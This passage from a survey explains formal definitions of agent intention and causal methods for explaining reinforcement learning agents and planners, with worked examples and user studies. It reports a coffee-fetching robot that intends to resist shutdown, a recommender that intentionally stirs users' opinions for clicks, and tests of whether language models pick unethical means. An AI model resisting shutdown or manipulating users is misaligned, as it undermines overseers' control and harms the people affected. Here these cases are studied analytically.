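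*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by fixing variables instead of removing them. Suppose some variables will take the values that the agent's chosen action would give them, whatever the agent does. The agent intended to affect those variables if some alternative action would then be at least as good as the one it chose, and if the variables belong to a smallest set with this property.

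We have to decide which alternatives to consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at one point. Program 1 would support five schools and four clinics, and program 2 would support two schools and five clinics. Each program costs one point to run, so program 1 is worth 8 points, program 2 is worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0.

If the alternative is doing nothing, the philanthropist intended to support both schools and clinics. Five guaranteed schools would be worth only 5 points and four guaranteed clinics only 4, but both together would be worth 9, which is more than 8. If the alternative is program 2, guaranteeing the five schools is enough, because program 2 would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Guaranteeing the four clinics instead would make program 2 worth only 5.

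Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard the second result as a problem because the philanthropist also cares about clinics, and they recommend comparing program 1 with doing nothing. But the two comparisons answer different questions: why the philanthropist gave anything, which both schools and clinics explain, and why the philanthropist chose program 1 over program 2, which schools alone explain.

The result also depends on which variables are in the diagram. In the loop version of the trolley problem, if hitting the man and killing him are separate variables, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him. If the diagram has only a variable for his death, the same definition implies that the bystander intended to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this simpler diagram is appropriate if the bystander can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

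Leaving out a variable can also make an intention disappear. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 points each and loses one point by studying. Intuitively, she intends to get both. But if good grades were guaranteed, she would also get the job and have no reason to study, so the smallest set contains only the grades. To include the job, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her. The job and the sense of accomplishment then form a smallest set.

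### An outcome that nobody could influence

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending a given outcome of it. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the agent consider the intended outcome possible, and that no other possible outcome of the same variable be better for the agent.

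Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in this addition. They describe an algorithm that shows people addictive videos and earns a reward when they watch. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best possible result whichever video it chose. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends viewing only when the user falls asleep. It therefore intends an outcome it can't influence, and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing it chose the videos to produce.

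Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related difficulty. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but doesn't exactly intend to, and might be happy with a smaller prize.

### Building a definition in three steps

Ward and colleagues first define intention for a single outcome. An agent intended to cause the outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce it.

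For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob and the fire burns uninsured tools worth 60, so the fire gains him 40 and doing nothing gains him 0. We can guarantee each effect in turn without a fire:

| Guaranteed without a fire | Value to Bob of doing nothing | Value to Bob of the fire | Intended? |
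|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance payment | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Destruction of Alice's car | 0 | 40 | No |
| Loss of the tools | −60 | 40 | No |

Bob knew that the fire would destroy the car, but this was a side effect. He also did not intend to lose his tools, although there is an instrumental control incentive on them, because a fire that spared them would be worth 100 to him instead of 40. The incentive test covers any effect on utility through a variable, including a loss that the agent accepts. An explanation of why Bob lit the fire has to include the payment, but it can leave out the tools unless someone asks what he lost.

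The second step allows for an agent having several reasons to act. Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Donating also puts her on the mailing list for a newsletter. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 20 to her and the donation costs 30, so donating is worth 30 overall. If she could have one of the benefits without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 20, so she would still donate. No single benefit therefore passes the first test, although all three were reasons to donate.

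Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and no smaller part of that set passes. Any two of Alice's benefits would be worth 40 without a donation, which is more than 30, so each benefit belongs to such a set. The newsletter belongs to none, because any set that passes with it would also pass without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had used the same method for a man who bombs a lunch table because he wants both people sitting there dead.

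Smallest sets can also include the steps of a plan. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and the effort of the three steps subtracts 3, so the plan is worth 7. If only the beans were guaranteed, doing nothing would not be as good as the plan, because there would still be no coffee. If all three steps were guaranteed, doing nothing would be at least as good, because the robot would get the coffee without effort. No two steps would be enough, so the robot intended all three. An explanation of its plan should therefore include resisting shutdown, even though its objective is only to get coffee.

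The third step restricts the guarantee to the circumstances in which the outcome gave the agent a reason to act. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine sails into the mines anyway, the spy didn't intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy sent.

The circumstances are again the values of the noise variables. The full definition compares the policy that the agent followed, π, with an alternative policy, π′:

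E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the variables in Y fixed, in the circumstances w, at the values they would have under π]

Each variable in Y can have its own set of circumstances, w. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome's variable is in Y, the actual circumstances are in that variable's w, and the condition would fail with any smaller Y or w.

### Did the recommender intend to stir opinions?

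For excitable users, the alternative to the political post is the plain post. If opinions were fixed as the political post would leave them, the plain post would get 0.48 clicks, more than the political post's 0.44. Opinion therefore meets the definition by itself. The recommender intentionally stirs opinions, and an explanation of its policy has to include them.

However, it doesn't intentionally stir every user whose opinion it changes. As before, suppose each user's two dice are the same for both posts, which gives 100 equally likely pairs of rolls. For 15 of these pairs, the user wouldn't click on the plain post, but would if their opinion were set to what it would be after the political post. In these 15 pairs, the opinion die shows 2 to 6, so only the political post stirs the user, and the click die shows 4 to 6, so the user clicks on the plain post only if stirred.

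Each of these pairs adds 0.01 to the plain post's 0.33 clicks, so it takes 11 of them to reach 0.44. Any 11 of the 15 are enough, so each of the 15 belongs to some smallest set. The political post stirs 60 users in every 100, but the recommender intentionally stirs only 15 of them. Of the other 45, the plain post would also have stirred 10, another 15 would have clicked on the plain post while calm, and 20 don't click at all.

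Which effects an agent intends also depends on the alternative policy. In Ward and colleagues' version of the recommender, half of the users like comedy, half like drama, and the algorithm knows each user's preference. It can keep everyone watching by showing them either addictive videos or videos they like. If the alternative is to show everyone comedy, the algorithm intends the addictive videos to make drama fans watch. If the alternative is to give users what they like, the addictive videos have no intended effect, because the alternative also keeps everyone watching. The objective explains why the algorithm didn't show everyone comedy, but not why it chose addictive videos over ones that people like.

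### Links to causes and incentives

Ward and colleagues proved that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause something that it believes it can't affect, which resolves the case of the sleeping user. The 15 users whom the recommender intentionally stirs are the same 15 who would not have clicked on the plain post, so the political post is an actual cause of their clicks.

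The reverse doesn't hold, because Bob's fire was an actual cause of the destruction of Alice's car. The agent's own model matters too. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man's driving caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to cause it this way.

The graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its utility. If there is such a path, some choice of equations makes the outcome intended. An explanation of an action's purpose can therefore omit every variable that isn't on such a path, even if we don't know any probabilities. For a variable on a path, we need the utilities and the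 equations to tell whether it was a purpose, such as the insurance payment, or an accepted cost, such as the tools.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The definition so far requires us to know what the agent believes and values, but for a trained system we may be able to observe only what it does. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the outcome belongs to a smallest set of outcomes with this effect, the agent intended to cause it. For example, if excitable users were certain to end up with the opinions that political posts produce, the recommender would switch to plain posts and get 0.48 clicks.

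The two versions agree if the agent maximizes its expected utility after every possible intervention and chooses its policy over the alternative only if that policy gives it strictly more utility. Without these conditions, almost anything that adapts can pass the behavioural test for intention, including a thermostat that turns off the heating when the sun warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent.

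### Tests on game-playing agents and language models

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. The evidence came from experiments published in 2022 by di Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues.

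One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behaviour, so getting the coin had not been its intention. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin. Everything the first agent did in training would have fitted the wrong explanation that it ran to the right to get the coin.

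Ward and colleagues considered it infeasible to check every possible set of outcomes, so they didn't check them all. Their result shows that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour, but the coin may still have played a part. They report no scores.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, by changing what the user said:

- A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin.
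- When its instructions were to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple.
- When GPT-4 also had the information that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana".

By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to seek help, to say "banana" and to say "monkey". But each result comes from a single conversation, so the results don't show how consistently GPT-4 behaves this way.

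Another conversation gave a less plausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result would mean that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. Any test that intervenes by changing the prompt could have similar side effects.

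Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) later ran a larger test in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, using multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 generated. In one, a user has a headache, and the possible responses include suggesting a painkiller, rest in a quiet room or alcohol. A second version adds that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model scores a point for intending to help if it chooses a helpful response to the first version and a different helpful response to the second.

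The smallest models scored lowest, while GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Mistral and Llama models scored close to perfect. Models further trained for conversation generally did better than those without that training. These 2024 results may partly measure how well a model understands the question. A model without any goals could still work out that the user doesn't need another painkiller if it understood the question well, and the researchers link the smaller models' low scores to weaker reasoning.

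The same study tested whether models would intentionally use unethical means to reach a goal. In one question, the goal is to get the user a better job, and the only suitable job belongs to the user's boss. The model can suggest discussing career plans or spreading rumours about the boss. A second version omits the statement that the boss's job is the only suitable one. A model intends the unethical result if it recommends spreading rumours in the first version but not in the second.

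The score measures whether a model stops acting unethically when it no longer has a reason to. Random answers would score 0.25, and the Claude models and the Llama models without conversational training scored close to this. GPT-3.5 had the highest score and Llama-13b-chat the lowest. Llama-13b-chat typically chose the unethical action in both versions, which earns no points, so its low score doesn't mean that it behaved well.

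### Plans with more than one decision

Ward and colleagues define intention only for diagrams with one decision and leave diagrams with several decisions to future work. The single decision can be the choice of a whole policy for an MDP, so the definition can cover an agent that makes thousands of moves in CoinRun.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' definition allows more than one decision. This matters in one of their stories, where a trolley is heading for one person. Throwing a switch would send it towards five people on a side track, but a second switch could then divert it onto an empty track. To explain why someone threw the first switch, we have to include their intention to throw the second.

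A diagram with one decision can represent this by treating throwing both switches as a single plan. This works if the person carries out the plan. If they throw the first switch and then panic, the explanation of the first action has to include a second action that never happened. The diagram also needs another decision node to show where they abandoned the plan.

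## Explaining the actions of reinforcement learning agents

Someone watching a reinforcement learning agent play a strategy game may want to know why it constructed one building and not another. Many such agents are model-free, which means they learn which actions bring rewards without learning how the game works. Researchers therefore have to supply a separate causal model to explain the agents' choices in terms of causes.

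In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explained the actions of an agent that plays StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build bases, raise armies and attack each other. They used a simplified version with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines and attack.

### A separate equation for each action

An action influence model is a structural causal model in which every arrow belongs to an action. A variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it. For example, the size of the agent's army depends on its supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains marines. The rewards are the variables with no outgoing arrows, in this example the enemy units and buildings destroyed. Unlike a causal influence diagram, the model has no decision node and no information links,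 so it doesn't show what the agent observed before it acted.

Madumal and colleagues produce explanations in three phases:

1. A person draws the graph.
2. While the agent trains, a program records each state, action and result, and uses these records to fit the equations by regression. A record of the agent building a depot updates only the equation for depots.
3. The program uses the graph and the equations to answer questions of the form "Why A?" and "Why not B?"

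The equations only need to be accurate enough for explanations, which is easier than learning everything about the game. But the second phase estimates only the effects that the person has drawn, so it can't add an arrow the person left out.

To check the equations, Madumal and colleagues used them to guess the agent's next action. Each equation predicted a variable's next value, and they guessed the action whose equation gave the largest change. With linear equations, the guesses were right 94.7 percent of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9 percent of the time for a two-legged walking robot, whose continuous actions the model can't handle accurately.

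### Keeping the two ends of the chain

To answer "Why A?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. A complete explanation includes every variable along the way. These are the variables that pass the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive, because each lies on a path from the action to something the agent gains. In a large graph there may be too many of them, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only three things:

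- the variable that the action changes directly,
- the rewards at the end of the chain, and
- the variables immediately before those rewards.

The first gives the immediate reason for the action. The other two, the rewards and the variables just before them, give the goal, which psychologists have found to be especially important when people explain actions. The variables are included because a reward alone is only a number.

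The chain for building a supply depot runs from depots to army size to destroyed units and buildings, so the minimally complete explanation includes every variable. In a longer chain, it can omit important ones. For example, a political post might influence the opinion of a user, who then quarrels with friends, so spends more evenings in the app and sees more advertisements, which earn the recommender its reward. The explanation would include the opinion, the advertisements and the reward. It would omit the quarrels, even though the user might care about them most, because it selects variables by their position in the chain rather than their importance.

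To answer "Why not B?", the program works out the conditions under which the agent would have chosen B and compares them with the actual situation. In one example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has 1 supply depot and would build barracks if it had 3 and everything else were the same. The program's answer is therefore that it is more desirable to build a supply depot to have more supply depots, as the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

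Building any supply depot gives the agent more supply depots, and barracks serve the same goal because their causal chain also runs through army size to the same two rewards. This answer omits the useful part of the comparison, the numbers 1 and 3, from which the user could learn what had to change before the agent would build barracks.

### A test with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people evenly into four groups and showed them clips of the agent playing. One group received no explanations. Another received sentences, based on a template from Khan and colleagues, that named a relevant variable the action was likely to increase. The other two received answers from the action influence model, one from its ordinary form and the other from a detailed form that also showed the smaller steps within each action.

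Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Action influence model, detailed | 10.20 |
| Action influence model, ordinary | 10.90 |

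The ordinary version did significantly better than both no explanations (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not do significantly better than either, so the extra variables brought no measurable benefit.

People also rated the ordinary explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the relevant-variable ones, but they didn't feel they understood the agent significantly better. Compared with no explanations, the only significant gain was in sufficiency of detail. None of the explanations significantly increased trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction to develop trust, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player.

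Predicting an agent's actions is a stricter test than rating its explanations, but a participant could do well by learning that the agent tends to build depots before barracks, without understanding why.

### Explaining an action by what it makes possible

Some actions matter mainly because they make others possible. In StarCraft II, the agent can't train marines until it has barracks. The same researchers asked 30 people to watch the agent and explain its behaviour in their own words, then sorted the content of the 240 explanations. People referred most often to the agent's actions and to features of the game, and next most often to time, describing what the agent would do later. One person wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

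The researchers also saw a more basic problem with their first method. Its equations describe the game, not the agent's policy, so they show why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses both problems. First, a program trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, which shows the variables that best predict each choice. The tree has as many endpoints as the agent has actions, which keeps it short enough to read. The program then keeps the variables in the tree that are also on the action's causal chain. Finally, a neural network uses sequences of past states and actions to predict the distal action, which is the later action that the current one enables.

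If an agent trains marines instead of building barracks, the original method's explanation would be that this gives it more army units, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The new explanation also includes that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training marines will enable the agent to attack.

In all six test environments, the tree predicted the agent's actions more accurately than the equations did. In StarCraft II, its accuracy was 97.4 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the best of the equations. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, it was 88.7 percent, compared with 69.7 percent.

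But the second step can discard what the agent responded to. A tree that imitated Mr Jones, who waters his lawn according to the weather forecast, would include the forecast. The program would then remove it because it isn't on the chain from watering to green grass, even though it is the only variable that explains why he watered today and not yesterday. The step works better in StarCraft II because the graph uses one node for both what the agent observes now and what its actions change later, such as the number of barracks.

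The researchers tested the new explanations on 90 people in three tasks built with StarCraft II. The agent fought an enemy in the first task and rescued a missing unit in the second. In the third, the agent and the participant had to build a series of structures together. Each person did one task without explanations, one with the original causal explanations and one with distal explanations. Participants predicted the agent's next action in the first two tasks and chose their own next action in the collaborative task. The table shows how often they were right.

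| Task | No explanations | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaboration | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanations in every task, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative task. People's ratings of the explanations followed a similar pattern. The researchers leave open why collaboration made such a difference. One possible reason is that a partner who knows what the agent is preparing to do can prepare for it too, whereas a spectator can often guess the next move from common sense.

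### Learning the graph from experience

Both methods need a person to draw the graph, which may be infeasible when there are many variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses a program to infer the graph's arrows from the agent's records. People still have to choose the variables and define the rewards.

The program draws an arrow from a variable at the current step to a variable at the next step if the two are still related after controlling for the action and all the other current variables. For example, the agent builds more supply depots as a game goes on, so the time and the number of depots rise together. But given the current number of depots and whether the agent is building more, the time doesn't help predict the number at the next step, so the program draws no arrow from time to depots.

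This procedure uses d-separation in reverse, inferring missing arrows in the graph from independence in the data. It finds the right graph assuming that variables at the next step do not affect each other within that step, and that any independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel out.

The program then trains a neural network to predict each variable from its parents in the graph. The network gives each parent a weight that depends on the action, and the program drops parents with low weights. The result is an action influence model, which also works when actions vary continuously. To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps and traces the paths from the current state to the rewards.

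Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a StarCraft II task in which the agent earns one point for each marine it produces. Asked why the agent built supply depots, the program gives this complete explanation:

- The number of depots rises from 7 to 11 immediately.
- The number of barracks rises from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three.
- The number of marines rises from 0 to 6 after four steps, which earns six points.

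The minimally complete version mentions only the marines and the points, so a beginner wouldn't learn what supply depots have to do with marines.

Both versions attribute the whole rise to the depots, although the agent also took other actions during those four steps. The game requires only one depot before a player can build barracks, and this agent already had seven, so the extra four weren't needed for the barracks. They may, however, have raised the limit on the number of marines. To measure what they contributed, we need to know how many marines the agent would have produced if it had done something else first. Yu and colleagues also define a contrastive explanation that makes this comparison by replacing the action and simulating the following steps.

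A graph learned from an agent's experience can also lack links that the agent rarely encountered. StarCraft II players know that more workers bring in more money, but the learned graph had no arrow from workers to money because the agent had rarely built more workers. Explanations based on this graph therefore couldn't give extra income as a reason to build a worker.

To measure how well the method finds causes, Yu and colleagues built a small artificial environment with known causes and many misleading correlations. The method recovered 99.3 percent of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97 percent when learning a separate graph for each action and 90 percent when using the network's weights without a graph. In StarCraft II, using the weights alone made time appear to be a cause of the number of supply depots.

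A graph with fewer arrows is easier to read but gives the network less information. Yu and colleagues prove that a stricter test for arrows can't improve the predictions of a well-trained network and may make them worse. To measure the effect in practice, they trained some agents on experience simulated by their model and others on experience simulated by networks that used every variable. The agents learned almost equally well in all four environments. The same model can therefore help to train an agent and explain its actions, so the explanations describe the world as the agent's training represented it. But the policy is still a separate neural network, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether their explanations helped people.

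### Modelling the planner instead of the world

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, chose to model the calculation that produces the policy. Their method is for agents that plan with a Markov decision process (MDP). Such an agent works out the value of each state s from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of the sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

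T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

Each quantity in this calculation becomes a variable in a causal graph. The arrows run from rewards, probabilities and later values to earlier values, and finally to the choice of action. They run backwards in time because the agent has to evaluate a state before it can decide to go there. A second, simpler graph shows how the features of the current state, called state factors, determine the action under a fixed policy.

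The program finds an explanation in four steps:

1. It builds the graph.
2. It arranges the graph in layers, so that each arrow leads only to the next layer. If the problem has no fixed end, it ignores everything beyond a chosen number of steps.
3. It removes variables that can't affect the action in question, and those that affect it only through other candidate causes.
4. It searches back from the action, layer by layer, for actual causes.

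Unlike the test for an actual cause in the braking example, this one also lets other variables take new values. A set of variables is a cause if changing it, perhaps along with some other variables, could have changed the action, and if keeping its original values would have preserved the action despite changes in those others. As before, an actual cause can't contain a smaller set that meets both conditions.

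Causes also receive a responsibility score. The basic score is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other variables that must also change for the action to change. A variable that can change the action by itself scores 1, and one that needs one other variable to change scores 1/2. The program used in the experiments also accounts for how many of the variable's alternative values would change the action.

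Someone has to decide in advance which variables the search may treat as causes. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) compares this to explaining a house fire. The fire needed oxygen, but we wouldn't usually name oxygen as a cause. The paper likewise treats the discount factor as background, although changing it could change the action.

### Why the robot turned left

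Nashed and colleagues use the example of a robot on a grid that has to avoid hazards and get repairs before it breaks down. Goals 1 to 4 have rewards of 80, −50, −40 and 100. At one junction, the robot can turn left or right, but its movements are partly random. Turning left is most likely to lead to goal 2, and turning right almost always leads away from goal 4, which has the highest reward.

A simplified calculation that ignores repairs, breakdowns and the penalty for each step shows how the search works. Turning left leads to goal 1 with probability 0.4 and goal 2 with probability 0.6, so it is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (−50) = 2. Turning right leads to goal 3 with probability 0.99 and goal 4 with probability 0.01, so it is worth 0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 100 = −38.6. The robot turns left because that has the higher value.

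To find out which rewards caused this choice, we can change them one at a time, within the program's limits of −100 and 100:

| Reward | Actual value | Value needed for the robot to turn right | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 80 | Below −21.5 | Yes |
| Goal 2 | −50 | Below about −118 | No |
| Goal 3 | −40 | Above about 1 | Yes |
| Goal 4 | 100 | Above 4,160 | No |

The causes are therefore the rewards at goals 1 and 3, as Nashed and colleagues also found for the full problem. Goal 3 has a higher responsibility score (0.55) than goal 1 (0.30), although the robot turned left to avoid goal 3. Goal 2 is the robot's most likely destination but not a cause, because no permitted change to its reward would alter the robot's choice. An explanation based on the consequences of turning left would include goal 2 and leave out goal 3.

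The result depends on the limits. If rewards could be as low as −200, goal 2 would be a cause as well.

The same method works for questions about probabilities. The chance that turning left leads to goal 2 is a cause, because the robot would turn right if that chance were high enough. The chance that turning right leads to goal 4 is also a cause.

In another version, the robot earns 2 points for each repair instead of losing 1. It still turns left, but now only the reward at goal 3 caused the choice. The robot plans to stop at the repair site and collect points there indefinitely, so it will never reach goal 1. The left turn alone would give no reason to suspect a badly designed objective, but Nashed and colleagues note that an explanation like this can reveal one.

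### What people preferred

Nashed and colleagues showed 189 people three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations of the car's actions. Four came from the causal method and cited state factors, rewards, probabilities or the values of future states. The other three came from earlier methods: Elizalde and colleagues' relevant variables, Khan and colleagues' analysis of rewards, and a method by Wang and colleagues that reports how likely different events are.

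The causal explanations based on state factors and on future values ranked highest, with no significant difference between them. Relevant variables came next, followed by the causal explanations based on rewards and on probabilities, and then by the other two earlier methods. For every type of explanation, people preferred the causal version to the earlier one. But they preferred relevant variables to causal explanations based on rewards or probabilities, so the kind of information mattered as well as the method. Their preferences didn't vary with age, gender or how often they drove.

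In one example, the relevant-variable method explained that the car had moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal method added that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. The causal explanation is clearly better, but it is also longer, which may be partly why people preferred it. The study didn't test whether the causal explanation helped people predict what the car would do, and it didn't include explanations from an action influence model.

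The 2025 version adds a second user study, on whether preferences depend on how much control a person has over the car, and again reports a strong preference for the causal explanations over those of other systems. It also separates finding the causes from choosing which ones to tell the user, and concentrates on finding them. The resulting list of actual causes must therefore still be narrowed to those a passenger needs to hear.

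Searching the state factors for causes can take a long time, because each additional factor multiplies the search time by at least four in the worst case. For large problems, Nashed and colleagues propose approximations that may miss some causes, such as limiting how many other variables can change at once.

### Comparing the two kinds of model

An action influence model explains an action by its effects on the world, while a model of the planner explains it by what made the planner choose it. If an agent that chooses at random happened to build a supply depot, the explanation from the action influence model would still be that depots support a larger army, which helps to destroy the enemy. This correctly describes what depots are for, but it had nothing to do with the agent's choice. Nashed and colleagues' method avoids this mistake because it looks only for variables that could have changed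 the action.

The planner's model has the opposite weakness. Its graph contains the probabilities of moving between whole states, but not the causal steps within each move. Suppose the recommender plans with an MDP that goes straight from the post to the click, with click probabilities of 0.44 for the political post and 0.33 for the plain one. Both probabilities are actual causes of the choice, because changing either enough would make the recommender choose the plain post. But the explanation would leave out the user's opinion, which is how the political post gets its extra clicks. An action influence model with arrows from post to opinion and from opinion to click would include it.

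That model would still leave out the user's type, which isn't on the chain from post to click because the post can't change it. The planner's graph of state factors would include the user's type as a cause. A user who asks "Why did you show me that?" may need both models to learn that the recommender responded to their type and gained by stirring their opinion.

The two methods also need different information. Madumal and colleagues' method needs a hand-drawn graph and a short list of actions, while Nashed and colleagues' full analysis needs the rewards and probabilities that the planner used. A model-free agent has no explicit probabilities to examine. Their method can still test which of the agent's inputs would have changed its action, but it can't trace the choice back through a planning calculation because the agent didn't make one.

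Neither method represents the decisions of other agents. In the StarCraft II graph, attacking leads directly to destroyed enemy units, with no node for how the enemy responds. If the agent wins a battle because the enemy retreats, the win will be explained by the size of the army, without mention of the enemy's decision.

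## Tracing one agent's effect through the others

When other agents respond to one agent's action, as when the enemy retreats in StarCraft II, their responses partly determine the outcome. Suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends a different drug and the patient recovers. The drug may have worked better, or the recommendation may have prompted the doctor to change the treatment. The recovery looks the same either way, but it is a reason to trust the system's choice of drugs only in the first case.

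An explanation of the effect of an agent's action therefore has to include some of the other agents' responses. These responses depend on whether the other agents can choose new policies or only follow their existing ones.

### Changes that the players know about in advance

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) shows what each player knows and wants, but not how the players choose their policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* adds this. Each decision gets a new parent that represents its policy, like the imaginary parent in Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance. Every other variable gets a parent that represents its probabilities or payoffs. Arrows run into each policy from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing it. These arrows can form a loop, because each player's best policy may depend on the other players' policies. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows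 represent causation no matter which policies the agents follow.

The main example is a worker who wants a job at a firm. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker gains 5 from getting the job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The only input to its hiring program is whether the worker went to university.

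The game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

- Nobody goes to university, and the program hires people without degrees. Workers average 5.
- Half of the hard workers go and no lazy ones do. The program hires all graduates and 80 percent of the others. Workers average 4.
- Everybody goes, and the program hires graduates but would hire a non-graduate at most 60 percent of the time. Workers average 3.5.

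Suppose the players are in the second equilibrium when a lottery starts to decide who goes to university, giving everyone a one in two chance. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, its program still hires all graduates and 80 percent of the others. Workers sent to university get an average payoff of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and the rest get 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the average across all workers is 3.75.

If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets its policy, it can work out that a degree no longer indicates who is hard-working. Hiring a random worker gains the firm 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average, while rejecting one loses 0.5, so the program hires everyone. Workers' average payoff is then 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. The lottery therefore makes workers better off if the firm knows about it, but worse off if it is secret.

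Hammond and colleagues call the secret lottery a post-policy intervention and the announced one a pre-policy intervention. A post-policy intervention changes a variable in the game and leaves the other players' policies unchanged. A pre-policy intervention changes one of the new parents, and the other players can choose new policies in response. The two differ in what the players know when they choose their policies, and this may not follow the order of events in the game.

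To explain the effect of the secret lottery, we have to include the program's policy but can leave out the firm's payoffs. To explain the effect of the announced lottery, we also need the payoffs, because they determine the new policy.

A graphical test shows which of the new parents can matter to a player's choice of policy. Once we know the program's policy, for example, the firm's payoffs make no difference to what the worker should do. But a change in those payoffs can still affect the worker by changing the program's policy. Suppose the firm's loss from hiring a lazy worker rises from 2 to 5. If this happens after both players have chosen their policies, the worker is no better or worse off. If they know about it beforehand, the first equilibrium disappears, because hiring everyone would lose the firm 1 on average, while rejecting everyone would lose it only 0.5.

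The distinction between seeing, doing and imagining applies to games as well. In the second equilibrium, three similar questions about a worker have three different answers:

| Question | Average for the worker |
|---|---|
| The worker went to university. How well off are they? | 4 |
| Someone secretly makes a worker go. How well off are they? | 3.5 |
| The worker didn't go. How well off would they have been if they had? | 3.33 |

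The program hires all graduates, so the answers differ only in the cost of studying. Everyone who chooses university is hard-working, compared with half of those forced to go and a third of those who chose not to go.

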